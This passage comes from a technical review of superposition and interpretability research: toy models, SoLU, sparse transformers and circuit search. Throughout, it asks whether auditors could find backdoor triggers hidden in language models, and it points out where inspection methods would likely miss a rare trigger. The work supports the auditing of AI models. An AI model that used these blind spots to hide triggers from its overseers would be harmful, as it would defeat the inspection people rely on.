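The pentagon meets this bound exactly, with a total of 5 × 3/2 = 7.5. For 100 features, the bound averages 1 per feature in 50 dimensions, 3 in 25 and 9 in 10. Interference rises faster and faster as the layer narrows.

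The number of features active at once also matters, more than the pentagon example suggests. With 1,000 features, each active on 1% of inputs, about ten others are active at the same time as any given feature. If the directions are random, the average squared overlap in m dimensions is 1/m, so ten active features of strength 1 typically disturb a reading by √(10/m), which is 0.32 in 100 dimensions and 0.63 in 25. A trigger with a normal reading of 1 would be hard to recognise reliably in the 25-dimensional layer, so the backdoor would sometimes fail or go off on ordinary inputs. Training can find better arrangements than random ones, but it can't get below the lower bound.

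Some combinations of features are lost completely. If three features have directions 120° apart and are equally active, they cancel out and h is zero, just as it is when no feature is active. The two inputs therefore can't be distinguished by any later computation.

The toy model therefore allows for both the crowding prediction and the spare-room prediction, at different widths. As a layer narrows, a rare feature would first lose its own dimension and share space with others, then disappear. The width at which each happens depends on how rare and how important the feature is, and on what else the layer has to store.

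### Polysemantic neurons without a shortage of space

An inspector can't tell how crowded a network is just by counting polysemantic neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores two features, each aligned with a different neuron. Rotating both feature directions by 45° makes each neuron respond to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular, so the features don't interfere.

Training can also produce polysemantic neurons when a network has more neurons than features, as *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) found in one network. The paper suggests that training is more likely to settle on an overlapping arrangement because there are many more ways to assign features to overlapping groups of neurons than to separate ones. Shi and colleagues describe another cause, in which the random starting weights happen to favour the same neuron for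 several features and training never separates them.

A wider network might therefore still have neurons that are hard to interpret. Barez and colleagues add that methods designed to extract features from superposition can also find interpretable features in networks without it, so finding such features doesn't prove that a network has superposition.

### Storing a feature and computing with it

A backdoor must store its trigger and also change the output when the trigger appears. Elhage and colleagues tested whether a network can compute in superposition by training one to output the absolute value of each input. The usual method needs two neurons per feature, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so 40 neurons could handle 20 features. When the features were rare enough, a network with 40 neurons and 100 features shared neurons between features and computed approximate absolute values for more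 than 40 of them.

In one such arrangement, a neuron takes in one feature with a weight of 2 and another with a weight of −½, then passes the result to their outputs with weights of ½ and 2, respectively. The second feature causes only a small error in the first feature's output, but the first causes a large error in the second's, which another neuron suppresses. Examining either neuron alone would give a misleading picture of what the pair does.

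A network needs more width to compute with features than to store them. Shi and colleagues credit Adler and Shavit (2024) with showing that the width needed to store N features can grow as slowly as log N, whereas a network design that can compute any chosen list of N pairwise ANDs needs a width of at least about √(N log N). (An AND output is active only when both of its inputs are.) For a million features, ignoring constant factors, these widths are about 20 and several thousand. The larger width assumes a fixed number of layers and limited precision, and it applies to a design that must handle every possible list. A backdoor is a single function, often a simple one, so it may need much less width.

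#### The dispute over compressed computation

A small network can appear to compute in superposition when it is doing something else. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, a task it calls compressed computation. A network that computed 50 of these functions perfectly and ignored the others would have an average squared error of 0.083 per active input. The trained network had an error of about 0.06, apparently because it computed more functions than it had neurons. The paper expressed doubt that this was the same phenomenon as computation in superposition, because the solution seemed to depend less than expected on how rarely the inputs were active.

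In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) traced the advantage to a side effect of the network's design. A connection that bypassed the neurons mixed the inputs slightly, so the network was in effect learning ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M describes the mixing. When they removed M, the advantage disappeared. The neurons had mostly learned the 50 strongest directions of M. Shi and colleagues note that these results come from single training runs, and Bhagat and colleagues did not fully explain how the original network worked.

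Heimersheim, who took part in that study, then helped find a version of the task that does seem to produce computation in superposition. In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the bypass and trained the network to minimise the fourth power of the error instead of its square. The fourth power penalises large errors much more heavily. For example, ignoring half the features might leave 50 errors of 0.8, while sharing neurons might leave 100 errors of 0.6. Ignoring half the features gives the lower sum of squares (32 against 36), but sharing neurons gives the lower sum of fourth powers (about 13 against 20).

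Accordingly, the network trained with squared error computed half the functions and ignored the rest, while the one trained with the fourth power of the error computed all 100 about equally well, though its outputs were somewhat too small. Each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron was shared by 10 to 12 features. To check this, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one feature's pattern of activations onto another feature's neurons. In every pair tested, the network's strongest output switched to the second feature.

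Both networks had too few neurons, but one dropped functions and the other mixed them. Which prediction comes true therefore depends on the training objective as well as the shortage of space. The mixed network could still be understood. Once Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim knew which neurons each feature used, a description with only three more numbers came within 13% of the trained network's loss. However, they knew all 100 features beforehand, and an inspector looking for an unknown trigger would not have that advantage.

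### Interference and adversarial examples

Interference could also give a network weaknesses that nobody planted. An adversarial example is an input with a small, chosen change that makes a network give a wrong answer. When directions overlap, an attacker can slightly change many features so that their interference adds up on one target feature. In the pentagon, a change of total size 1, spread over the five features in the best proportions, can shift one feature's total by √2.5, or about 1.58. Without overlap, the same size of change could shift that total by at most 1.

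Elhage and colleagues found that vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled in their toy networks as superposition formed, and that it closely followed the number of features per dimension. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) argues that superposition may be a main cause of adversarial examples in general. Shi and colleagues report that that paper's toy models show a correlation of about 0.99 between vulnerability and estimated features per dimension. They also describe an experiment by Stevinson and others (2026) in which a simple classifier's directions became perpendicular when it had as many dimensions as classes, and all 1,000 attacks failed.

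The evidence from larger networks is mixed. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, 2025) estimated how many features networks used before and after training to resist adversarial examples. If superposition made networks vulnerable to these examples, the number should fall as the networks become more robust. It fell when the task was complex or the network was small, but could rise when the task was simple and the network had spare capacity. These estimates depend on how well another program recovers the features, so they don't rule out a link, but superposition is clearly not the whole explanation.

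If narrowing a network does create more adversarial examples, it may also make planted triggers harder to find, because trigger inversion might find one of these accidental weaknesses instead of the backdoor. None of these studies tested this.

### Using fewer neurons at a time

Compressing a model by limiting how many units are active may have the opposite effect from narrowing a layer. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains several blocks of neurons, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Inactive experts use almost no computation. Elhage and colleagues therefore predicted less superposition in these models, since splitting a polysemantic neuron into several specialised ones need not require more computation if only one runs at a time.

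Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested the prediction in toy models with 100 features. They compared an ordinary network of 20 dimensions with networks that split 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The ordinary network stored the most features per dimension, and this ratio fell towards one as the number of experts rose. Features in different experts can't interfere if only one expert is active. The abrupt changes between dropping, overlapping and separating features also mostly disappeared.

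The network with experts had less overlap, but it rebuilt its inputs less accurately than the ordinary network at every level of sparsity. The gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. Chaudhari and colleagues warn that their simple experts and artificial data may not represent large language models.

Some evidence also comes from real models. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) found that neurons in the experts of mixture-of-experts language models are significantly less polysemantic than neurons in ordinary language models. It proposes that inspectors interpret each expert as a unit. The finding fits the prediction, but it can't show that superposition itself is lower because the paper measures neurons and not the overlap between feature directions.

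Penalising activations during training can also reduce superposition. In the toy model, a penalty on the total size of the activations in h removed superposition, but the network dropped less important features and had a higher loss. SoLU, an activation function that favours a few strongly active neurons, was a similar attempt to make language models easier to read. Shi and colleagues also describe work by Kong and others (2026), who split neurons into more neurons with fewer connections each, without changing the number of nonzero weights. The neurons became less polysemantic and accuracy improved. Making a network's weights or activations sparse while keeping it wide may therefore make it easier to read, whereas narrowing it may make it harder to read.

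### What remains a hypothesis in language models

Experiments have shown that small networks can store and compute in superposition. Many researchers work from the hypothesis that large language models do this too, but the evidence is indirect. Shi and colleagues describe a study by Gurnee and others (2023) in which the summed activations of three neurons almost perfectly distinguished one compound word from other phrases containing the same tokens, although each neuron also responded to unrelated phrases. Superposition would produce this pattern, but the study did not try to show that the layer held more features than neurons.

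More evidence comes from how loss changes with model size. In a toy model with strong superposition, loss falls in proportion to 1/m as the width m increases. Liu and others (2025) fitted the same kind of curve to open language models and found an exponent of 0.91, close to the predicted 1. But they treated each token as one feature and examined only the final layer, so their result provides little evidence about the layers where a backdoor might operate.

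Gong, Lai and colleagues report in *Signal in the Noise* that language models with different designs and training share some polysemantic structure, and that this structure affects their behaviour. If so, someone could look for useful interference between features in an open model and try it on a closed one. The result doesn't show that a lack of dimensions caused the sharing, since models trained on similar text may learn similar associations anyway.

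We don't know how much of the polysemanticity in any large model comes from superposition, because nobody has separated its effects from those of rotation, starting weights and training noise. Some features also don't fit the toy model, which represents each feature as a single direction. Shi and colleagues cite language models that represent the days of the week as points on a circle, which takes two dimensions.

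The number of features in a real layer is also unknown. Sparse autoencoders, which expand a layer's activations into a much longer list of candidate features, can produce millions of entries. But many may overlap, so the length of the list doesn't establish how many features the model has. Without a reliable count, nobody can say how close a language model is to the width at which a rare trigger would have to share dimensions with other features or disappear.

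## An activation function that clarified some features and hid others

A designer who doesn't know how many features a layer holds can still discourage superposition by penalizing the network for spreading a feature over several neurons. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic tried this on language models a few months before many of them published *Toy Models of Superposition*. They wanted neurons that people could read, and nobody was trying to hide anything. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that their new activation function, SoLU, made more neurons readable. It also reports signs that SoLU hid other features from anyone who looked only at those neurons.

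### Favouring one neuron over many

Many language models use an activation function called GeLU, which is similar to a smoothed ReLU. It is roughly x × sigmoid(1.7x), where the sigmoid turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. Each neuron's activation therefore depends only on its own total. SoLU replaces the sigmoid with softmax, which makes the neurons in a layer compete:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

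Here x is the list of totals for the whole layer. Softmax raises e to the power of each total and divides each result by the sum of all the results. This gives every neuron a share between 0 and 1, and the shares add up to 1. SoLU then multiplies each total by that neuron's share.

Suppose a layer has four neurons. If the first has a total of 4 and the others have 0, the first gets a share of 0.95 and an activation of 3.8. If each of the four has a total of 1, each gets a share of 0.25 and an activation of 0.25. A feature carried by one neuron passes through almost unchanged, while a feature spread over several comes out weak, so training should tend to give features their own neurons. SoLU is a soft form of activation sparsity because it shrinks weak activations without setting them to zero.

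SoLU made neurons easier to read, but on its own it made models perform like ordinary ones 30% to 50% smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. Elhage and colleagues say they would expect this if the models had been relying on superposition. They then added a standard step called LayerNorm after SoLU, hoping to correct the scale of the activations and make training easier. This restored the lost performance, and SoLU models with one to 64 layers (about 50 billion weights) performed like ordinary models between 0.95 and 1.05 times their size.

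### How LayerNorm restores a faint feature

LayerNorm subtracts the average of a layer's activations from each one and divides the results by their standard deviation. The division removes any difference in overall size, so a list of small numbers and the same list multiplied by 100 give the same result. LayerNorm usually also applies a learned scale and shift, which the example below leaves out.

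The table shows two features through both steps, first separately and then together. One is spread over four neurons and the other is on a single neuron.

| Active feature | Totals | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | (1, 1, −1, −1) | (0.44, 0.44, −0.06, −0.06) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
| Single-neuron | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |
| Both | (5, 1, −1, −1) | (4.89, 0.02, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.57, −0.58, −0.58) |

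In the first row, the activations after SoLU average 0.19, with a standard deviation of 0.25. LayerNorm therefore turns 0.44 back into 1 and −0.06 back into −1. An observer who reads the activations before LayerNorm sees a weak feature that looks unimportant, although the next layer receives it at full strength. Elhage and colleagues interpreted their neurons from the values before LayerNorm.

The third row shows that the recovery depends on which other features are active. When the single-neuron feature is present, it takes nearly the whole share, and LayerNorm barely restores the spread feature. This matches the hypothesis of Elhage and colleagues that SoLU creates two tiers of features, where those aligned with neurons dominate when present and the others have a large effect only when no aligned feature is active.

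Part of what the observer sees has no effect on the model at all. Softmax divides every value in the layer by the same sum, and LayerNorm cancels that division:

LayerNorm(SoLU(x)) = LayerNorm(x × eˣ)

A model that used x × eˣ would have different activations before LayerNorm but produce the same outputs, so the strength of an activation at that point is a poor guide to how much it matters. An auditor who ignored all activations below 0.5 in the example would miss the spread feature. Reading after LayerNorm would show the feature's full strength, but the auditor would still have to work out that four neurons, each of which may also serve other features, jointly represented it.

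### The blinded study of 660 neurons

Elhage and colleagues compared SoLU models with ordinary ones at five sizes, taking 60 neurons from each model. They took another 60 from a 16-layer model that had the extra LayerNorm but not SoLU. Some of the researchers then judged the neurons without knowing which model each came from, spending one or two minutes per neuron reading about 20 passages that activated it strongly. A neuron counted as interpretable if a single rule, such as "any phrase relating to music", explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

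In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60%. With 240 neurons of each kind, chance is very unlikely to explain the increase. In the 64-layer model, the share rose only from 33% to 42%, or from about 20 neurons to 25, which could easily be due to chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in the largest model may represent more sophisticated concepts that take longer than two minutes to recognise, but they don't know why the benefit shrank.

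The model with only the extra LayerNorm scored about halfway between the other two models, so SoLU itself may account for only part of the gain. One evaluator also saw a larger improvement, from about 20% to 60%, while the other two evaluators saw one from about 40% to 60%. That evaluator was less willing to overlook weak activations, which SoLU had already reduced by the point where the evaluators read them.

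A more serious weakness of the measure is that passages that activate a neuron strongly can't show whether it also responds weakly to unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged this in a note added after publication. They had hoped that neurons with one clear meaning at high activation would usually have one meaning overall, but further experiments made them more pessimistic, especially about models designed to make strong activations clear. SoLU is designed to do that, so they measured the strong activations, where it should help most, and left out the weak ones, where it may hide features.

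#### What one neuron responded to weakly

To check for hidden features, Elhage and colleagues looked at examples from the full range of activation strengths, both before and after LayerNorm. They took a closer look at one neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", especially when they described parts of the body. One of them sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted that description. At low activation levels, unrelated examples were much more common after LayerNorm than before it.

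One would expect this if LayerNorm was restoring features that SoLU had suppressed. The evidence is limited, because the researcher examined one neuron informally and knew which examples came from after LayerNorm. Elhage and colleagues say the results may be biased, but they considered the effect too striking to dismiss and report the same impression from looking at a variety of other neurons.

They warn that looking only at the activations before LayerNorm could give "a false sense that one understands all the features". The hidden features may matter to the model's performance and may be harder to study than they would be in an ordinary model.

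### Why the researchers still saw a gain

Elhage and colleagues still consider SoLU an improvement because it let them understand many features they could not find before. Despite considerable effort, they had made almost no progress understanding the first MLP layer of ordinary models. In SoLU models they quickly found early neurons that recognised words split across several tokens, and three that each responded to the word "die" in a different language (German, Dutch or Afrikaans). A neuron in a middle layer responded to numbers only when they counted people.

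Some neurons' interpretations had better evidence than a quick reading. In a one-layer model, a neuron affects the output only by raising or lowering the scores of particular tokens, and its weights show which ones. One neuron was active on base64, an encoding that looks like random letters and digits. Its weights raised the scores of tokens common in base64 text and lowered those of ordinary English words, which confirmed the interpretation.

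These are good reasons for a researcher who wants to learn how language models work in general, since every newly understood feature is useful. They are less reassuring for an auditor who must rule out one unwanted feature, because SoLU may have made that feature harder to see. Elhage and colleagues did not plant any backdoors, so it is unknown whether a backdoor's trigger would get its own neuron or be spread over many.

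Restoring a model's performance may not restore all the information in its layers either. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) joined the early layers of one small language model to the later layers of another through a trained linear connection. The loss was higher when early SoLU layers fed into later GeLU layers than when early GeLU layers fed into later SoLU layers. Joining two SoLU models worked better than joining two GeLU models, so SoLU models are not simply harder to connect. Brown and colleagues conclude that SoLU layers may carry less useful information, although the two kinds of model perform similarly on ordinary tests. The models had at most 13 million weights, so this may not apply to large ones.

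### Stricter limits on active neurons

A stricter design would set weak activations to exactly zero, since rescaling can't bring back a zero. Anthropic tried the most extreme version, in which only one neuron can be active at a time. This makes superposition impossible, but *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports that individual neurons were still polysemantic.

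They explain this with a toy model with one neuron that is either on or off. Each input has exactly one of four equally common features, and each feature determines a different next token. Language models train on cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. If the neuron turns on only for feature A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but otherwise has to split its probability evenly among three tokens. Its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron turns on for both A and B, the model always has to split its probability between two tokens, but its average loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69.

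The result depends on the loss function. With squared error, both arrangements score exactly 0.5, so training doesn't favor the polysemantic neuron. But language models aren't trained on squared error, and Bricken and colleagues conclude that architectural changes can't make them fully monosemantic.

Strictly limiting how many neurons can be active at once can still make them much easier to interpret. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a five-layer language model that allows only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active at a time. They asked another language model to describe 100 of the neurons and then use each description to predict which of 20 new passages would activate that neuron.

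| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| Ordinary model with the same loss | 60.5% |
| Ordinary model with the same number of neurons | 66.7% |
| Sparse model | 86.6% |

This test is harder to pass than the one from 2022 because the neuron is inactive on half the passages. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer to reach the same loss as the ordinary model. It was also trained only on simple children's stories, so it has few abstract concepts to represent.

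Korznikov and colleagues then trained a layer of 1,024 ordinary neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. Each neuron in the smaller layer drew most of its activity from about 150 of the original neurons. One of them combined original neurons for body parts, verbs after "they", and expressions of time. This looks like the predicted crowding in a language model, but the smaller layer also had no limit on how many neurons could be active at once. The wide ordinary model's 66.7% score suggests that removing the limit might have caused much of the mixing even if the layer had stayed wide.

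Strict limits can also hurt performance when they apply to more of the model. In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) kept only the 64 strongest values in the main list of activations that each layer passes to the next, and did this in most layers of their models. Individual neurons responded to a narrower range of tokens, but in a 24-layer model with 2,048 values per token, accuracy on a set of easy science questions fell from 64.1% to 32.6%. Guessing would score about 25%. This result contradicts the paper's claim that the limit does not materially harm performance.

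### SoLU in small image networks

Networks with few weights might depend more on superposition and so lose more accuracy when SoLU discourages it. Hollard, Mohimont and colleagues tested this in *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models* (2025), using networks designed for phones and other small devices. These networks use bottlenecks, blocks that expand or reduce the number of values representing an image. The researchers added SoLU, followed by LayerNorm, at the end of each bottleneck and measured accuracy on CIFAR-10.

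| Type of block | Fall in accuracy with SoLU |
|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 and V3 | nearly 50% |
| MobileNeXt with its usual normalisation | 42% |
| MobileNeXt with LayerNorm instead | 4% |
| ConvNeXt | about 1% |

LayerNorm therefore didn't always restore the performance lost with SoLU, although it had in Anthropic's language models. Hollard and colleagues conclude that the networks whose performance dropped sharply had relied on interference between features.

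Their other measurements make this explanation doubtful. Most features in the original MobileNetV3 pointed in separate directions, yet adding SoLU cut the network's accuracy by about half. It also made the features overlap more, although SoLU is supposed to reduce overlap. The choice of normalisation made a large difference in MobileNeXt, so SoLU may simply have disrupted training in some designs. The study also didn't test whether people could interpret the neurons more easily.

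Even where SoLU works well, it limits activations at only one point in each layer, and the rest of the network can adapt around that point, as the models did with LayerNorm. Barez and colleagues conclude that such local limits may leave the incentive for superposition in place. They see this as a reason to constrain the whole network instead, for example by making most of its weights zero.

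## Language models trained with almost all weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be exactly zero. This constraint applied to every weight matrix and bias, including the table that turns tokens into numbers.

### Keeping only the largest weights

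Training begins with a dense network, in which any weight can be nonzero. After each training step, the procedure sets all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. The share it keeps shrinks gradually, usually over the first half of training. A weight at zero can become nonzero again if a later update makes it large enough, so the network can keep rearranging its connections. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end.

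Gao and colleagues also limit activations, but only mildly, keeping the largest quarter at each point. Stricter limits worsened the trade-off between ability and readability. One part of the model stays dense, a table that adjusts the score of each possible next token based only on the latest token, so the rest of the network doesn't need to memorise common token pairs.

The method limits the number of connections but leaves the network wide. When Gao and colleagues widened a model without adding nonzero weights, it predicted text better and its circuits became smaller. In a wider model, the same number of connections can be arranged in more ways, and the arrangement also stores information. Reducing the number of nonzero weights at a fixed width gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. These results fit the evidence from toy models that a network is easier to read when it is sparse and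 wide than when it is narrow.

In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao explains the appeal of setting most weights to zero. In a dense network, some weights may exist only because features overlap, and an inspector has to separate these "interference weights" from the useful ones. Zeroing most weights is a simple way to ensure that each part of the network interacts with only a few others.

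### The smallest circuit for each task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of Python code. In one, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must track whether a variable holds a set or a string.

They then searched for the smallest circuit, a set of nodes joined by edges, that could do each task. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads or writes one value in the main list of activations. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. They gave every node an on-off switch and trained the switches to keep both the task's loss and the number of active nodes low. A node that was off stayed at its average activation over the training text, so it carried no information about the current input. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to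 a typical probability of about 86% for the correct answer.

At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those of a dense model that predicted text equally well. Each circuit could do its task with every other node frozen, so it was sufficient. The circuits were also necessary, because performance on a task collapsed when Gao and colleagues removed its circuit and left the rest of the network running. The necessity test matters because a network might have two ways of doing a task, and a sufficient circuit could include only one.

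### How the model closes a quotation

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It relies on an attention head, which compares a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each earlier token, then copies a "value" mainly from the tokens whose keys match best.

Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to the opening quotation mark. One is active for either kind of mark, so it detects that a string has begun. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value. At the end of the string, the head therefore attends to the opening mark, not the text in between, and copies the type of mark. A positive value raises the score of a closing double mark, and a negative value raises the score of a closing single mark.

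Every step of this account refers to particular weights that an inspector can change. The account simplifies slightly by treating the head's query as constant. Forcing the query to be constant raised the loss on the training text by 0.000026 per token, and removing it raised the loss by 0.000147, so about a sixth of the query's effect on the loss came from variation that the account leaves out. That amount is too small to matter for closing quotations, but the average over ordinary text could be this small even if the effect on a few unusual inputs were large.

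### A failure predicted from the circuit

In another task, the model must decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. Gao and colleagues found that the model approximates the nesting depth by averaging. One attention channel is active at each opening bracket, and an attention head spreads its attention evenly over the text, so its output is the average of that channel over all the tokens so far. A later head applies a threshold, and the model writes two closing brackets if the average is high enough.

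An example with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1 and the threshold is 0.15. After ten tokens, a flat list with one opening bracket averages 0.1 and a nested list with two averages 0.2, so the model gets both right. If a comment earlier in the code contains a stray opening bracket, the flat list also averages 0.2 and the model treats it as nested. If the nested list grows to 20 tokens without another opening bracket, its average falls to 0.1 and the model treats it as flat.

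Gao and colleagues predicted two mistakes from the circuit and then produced both in the full model. A bracket in a comment made the model close a flat list with two brackets, and lengthening a nested list made it use only one. The long-list mistake also occurred in dense models of similar ability, which were not designed to be readable.

Of the experiments covered so far, this one gives the best evidence that sparsity can expose unintended behaviour. Gao and colleagues didn't need to know about the failure beforehand, because they could work out which inputs to try by reading the mechanism. Dense models make the same mistake, which suggests that they also use some kind of average but doesn't establish that they have the same circuit. However, the failure is an ordinary flaw in a method the sparse model uses all the time. A backdoor would be harder to find this way if its parts did nothing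 during the task under study.

### What stays hard to read

Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple, then interpreted each by hand in roughly one researcher-day. They also counted all the connections between each circuit's main components and the rest of the network, to judge whether someone could have found the circuit without knowing the task.

| Task | Main components | Their connections | Prospects without knowing the task |
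|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a quotation | 4 | 41 | Hopeful |
| Remembering a variable's type | 7 | 100 | May be difficult |
| Counting brackets | 6 | 283 | Probably difficult |

The quotation circuit uses only 9 of its 41 connections. The explanation of the task does not cover the other 32, which may serve other behaviours. For simplicity, the description of the bracket circuit also leaves out 59 components, with another 1,217 connections.

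Some nodes had one clear meaning throughout the training text. One node was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. But in more complex tasks, a concept was often spread across several nodes that also served other purposes, though this happened less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little of this superposition may be useful to the model, or that much wider models would need less of it.

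The size of an activation can also carry information. A node in the bracket circuit has different activation levels outside a list, inside a list, and inside a nested list, so an inspector who knows only when it is active doesn't know what information it passes to later layers. Gao and colleagues tried replacing every node's activation with one of two fixed values, which often worked, but not for all tasks. The dishonest trainer in the 2018 pruning experiments could also use activation size to carry information.

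The most important limit for an auditor is that researchers find circuits only for the tasks they think to test. The 20 tasks cover a small part of what even these models do, and OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says that "large parts of their computation remain uninterpreted". The full model could contain a backdoor and still yield a clean, correct circuit for closing quotations.

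### Circuits that misdescribe the network

Even on a known task, a small circuit may not match what the full network does. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained sparse models on simple English stories and repeated the search on three tasks. The sparse models had smaller circuits on two tasks, but only some did on the third, predicting question marks.

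Drori then ran the search on a nonsense task, in which the model had to follow a male name with "is" and a female name with "when". The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, which required "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes. The search had evidently assembled a circuit for a task that the model had no reason to have learned.

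Another test used sentences with two names, where the correct pronoun ("him" or "her") matched the first name. In the search examples, the names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name or by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second. Drori ran the search 100 times, and 77 runs reached the target loss. When both names had the same gender, many of the circuits from those 77 runs almost always gave the wrong pronoun. The full model was right on 81% of such sentences, so it couldn't have been relying on the rule in those circuits.

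An inspector looking for hidden computation would face the same problem. The search keeps the parts of the network needed for the examples it receives and may discard the rest, including any parts that respond to a trigger absent from those examples.

Normalisation explains some of the misleading circuits. Removing most nodes makes the final activations smaller, and the network's last normalisation step then scales them up, much as LayerNorm restored faint features in SoLU models. A few nodes that contributed little in the full model can therefore determine the pruned model's answer. When Drori held the scaling at its original level, the circuits became much larger, but in one of two models they generalised worse.

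Drori's evidence counts more against the search method than against sparse training. Drori set unused nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues held them at their average values. Drori thinks using averages might have given more faithful circuits, but that these would have had about 100 nodes even for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name.

The choice of method also affects comparisons between models. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained models to predict the next step in short logical proofs, then compared the circuits of a dense model with those of a model in which 75% of the weights were zero. The circuits shared few groups of connections, sometimes hardly more than expected by chance. They appeared to share many attention heads, but this overlap fell sharply when Sheng and Fu chose among heads with equal scores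 at random instead of by a fixed rule. An auditor who reports that two models share a circuit therefore needs to say how they found and compared the circuits.

### Reading one weight at a time

An inspector could study what each weight does across all kinds of text, without first choosing a task. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tried this on weights from MLP layers. They set one weight to zero, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write a short rule describing those places, such as "the current token is *import* or *from*".

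They tested each rule by restoring the removed weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it did not. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. If restoring it where the rule applies brings the loss down to 2.001, the rule accounts for 90% of the weight's effect. If restoring it everywhere else brings the loss down only to 2.009, the other places account for 10%. A rule is good if it accounts for at least 75% of the effect and applies to no more than half the text, and the other places account for at most 25%.

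The table shows the share of nonzero weights with rules that passed reliably on ten new samples of text.

| Model | Share of weights explained |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' code model, about 99% zeros | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse story model, about 98% zeros | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense story model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

The two story models have the same design and training text, so the difference between them is good evidence that sparsity helped. The percentages are less certain, because they changed by up to about 30 points depending on which language model wrote the rules, although the order of the four models stayed the same.

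Individual weights can also show distinctions that a neuron's label leaves out. One neuron in the code model seemed to detect digits. It had nine nonzero incoming weights, and their rules separately covered one-, two- and three-digit numbers, along with other patterns.

These rules describe when a weight matters but not what it then does. They also cover only a few neighbouring tokens, so they can't express ideas like "inside an open string". A more serious problem for an auditor is that the method infers a weight's role from its effect on ordinary text. A weight that mattered only when a rare trigger appeared would have almost no measurable effect there, so the method would probably leave it unexplained. The missing explanation wouldn't look suspicious, because even in the best model 85% of the nonzero weights have no reliable rule.

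### The cost, and ways around it

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and to run as dense models of similar ability. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones, because graphics processors handle scattered zeros poorly. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still called it a challenge to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

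#### Bridges to dense models

Gao and colleagues therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside small converters, called bridges, that translate between the two models' activations before each attention and MLP layer. The training objective rewards accurate translation. It also rewards hybrids, which start in one model and finish in the other, for matching the dense model's predictions.

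They tested the bridges by changing a feature in the sparse model and translating the change into the dense one. One channel in the sparse model recorded the type of quotation mark. They gave the models a double-quoted string and changed the channel as if the string had single quotes. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply. A similar change to a channel that detected lines beginning with "while" or "if" made the dense model more likely to end a line with a colon, though the effect was weaker.

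These results cover two channels that Gao and colleagues picked by hand in four-layer models. They suggest that a bridged model trained on a narrow subject, such as deception, could help inspect a large one. But the bridges learn from a sample of text, and if that sample contains no trigger, training doesn't require the sparse model to imitate a backdoor.

#### Splitting dense weights into sparse ones

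Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, published a cheaper method in August 2026. They replace each weight matrix of a trained dense model with a product of two matrices that are mostly zeros:

W ≈ AB

Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. Low-rank compression uses a small number of units, but here the number can be large because the saving comes from giving each unit few connections.

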